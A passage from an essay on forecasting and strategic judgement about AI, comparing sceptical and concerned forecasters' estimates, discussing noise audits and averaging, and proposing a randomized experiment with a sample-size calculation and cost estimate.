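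The two groups disagreed more about the years after 2030. Both thought that AI would very probably outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant intellectual work by 2100 (the median sceptic put the chance at 90%, and the median concerned participant at 88%). But the concerned group's median estimate of when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Their estimates of the chance of a wider set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years were fairly close, at 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, and about how well society would respond.

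The two groups also had a more basic disagreement that went beyond AI. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from the large animals that died out on most continents after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. The concerned participants were also more willing to trust an argument with many steps.

People on both sides said they would learn a lot from seeing whether their peers changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think the more likely reason is that a change of mind would be a sign of new evidence, rather than that participants would follow their friends. Either way, if a few respected people changed their minds, many others could too.

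Personality may matter as well. In a summary on the forum run by the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the researchers note that sceptics tended to spend longer on each question and meet more deadlines. The difference in hours therefore can't show what extra effort does, because the people who put in more hours already differed from the others.

### From geopolitics to AI strategy

The Good Judgment Project's questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and forecasters could see their scores. Most strategic questions about AI don't resolve that quickly or produce scores. Researchers therefore can't select the top 2% of judges, as the project did, on questions such as whether a long lead for one AI project is dangerous, because nobody has a score.

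The advice to look for similar past cases only partly helps with questions about AI. Both sides in the AI study had looked for such cases, but they disagreed about which ones were similar. A 45-minute course can remind people to ask how often coast guards and fishermen clash, but they would still have to judge whether the arrival of advanced AI is more like the spread of electricity or the spread of humans.

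Reducing noise is more promising, because an organisation can measure some of it without knowing the right answer. It could give the same proposal to several analysts separately, or to one analyst twice, months apart, and see how much the assessments vary. INSEAD (2023) recommends such noise audits in slides on the model. If two grantmakers at the same foundation would judge the same proposal very differently, its chance of funding depends partly on which of them reads it.

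But some differences of opinion are real disagreements rather than noise, and averaging can hide them. The ordinary average of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%, while the geometric mean, which some forecasters prefer for small probabilities, is about 1.5%. A government might act very differently on those two numbers, and neither side in the study believed either of them.

The benefits of teamwork probably carry over in part to AI strategy. Members of an AI strategy team can share news articles and reasons, as the forecasting teams did. But teams in the tournament soon learned from events when they had talked themselves into a mistake, while an AI strategy team could go on making one for years.

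### The missing experiment

For fairly little money, a funder could pick analysts at random to study a strategic question about AI, and later compare their judgement with that of analysts who didn't study it.

The organisers would recruit 300 policy analysts who have never worked on AI, test their forecasting, and randomly divide them into three groups. The first group would read a ten-page briefing of established facts and then spend 80 hours studying and arguing about whether the leading AI project should be far ahead of its rivals. The second would read the same briefing but spend the 80 hours on an unrelated problem, such as preparing for a pandemic. The third would work on the unrelated problem without reading the briefing. Everyone would then answer the same questions about AI on the same day.

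If the second group did as well as the first, and both beat the third, the facts alone would explain the improvement. If the first group did best, studying and arguing must have added something. The unrelated problem ensures all groups get the same pay and practice.

The answer to the strategic problem would depend on the answers to the forecasting questions, which would resolve after one, three and five years. These might include how far ahead the leading company will be and whether it will use its lead to delay a risky system. The organisers would count each participant in their assigned group, including those who stopped studying but still gave forecasts. Otherwise the first group might look better only because its least interested members had left.

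If studying improved scores by 0.4 standard deviations, then to have an 80% chance of detecting it, the organisers would need this many people in each group:

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.4² = 98

Paying 300 people $60 an hour for 80 hours each would cost about $1.4 million, a small fraction of 1% of what funders expected to spend on AI safety in 2026.

Even in a large enough study, analysts who argue with each other for weeks may all come to believe, say, that rivals always catch up quickly. If that happens to be true over the next five years, all 100 will score well because of one shared guess. The organisers could reduce this problem by using ten strategic questions instead of one, with 30 analysts studying each. Everyone would then be in the study group for one question and the control group for the other nine, and one lucky guess would matter much less.

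Eighty hours is also far less than a career. The organisers could give some people 20 hours and others 400 to see whether the benefit keeps growing or soon levels off. If it levelled off after 20 hours, that would be a reason to doubt that large teams of full-time strategists forecast much better than well-briefed outsiders, though the strategists might still find considerations that outsiders miss.

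Forecasts are only part of strategic judgement, so the analysts would also write recommendations. Raters who didn't know which group had written them could grade the reasoning. For small decisions that come up often, a funder could also test the advice. Given 200 similar applications for training grants, it could follow the first group's advice on a random half and the control group's on the rest, then compare the results three years later. It couldn't do this with a decision such as whether to pause AI development, which the world may face only once.
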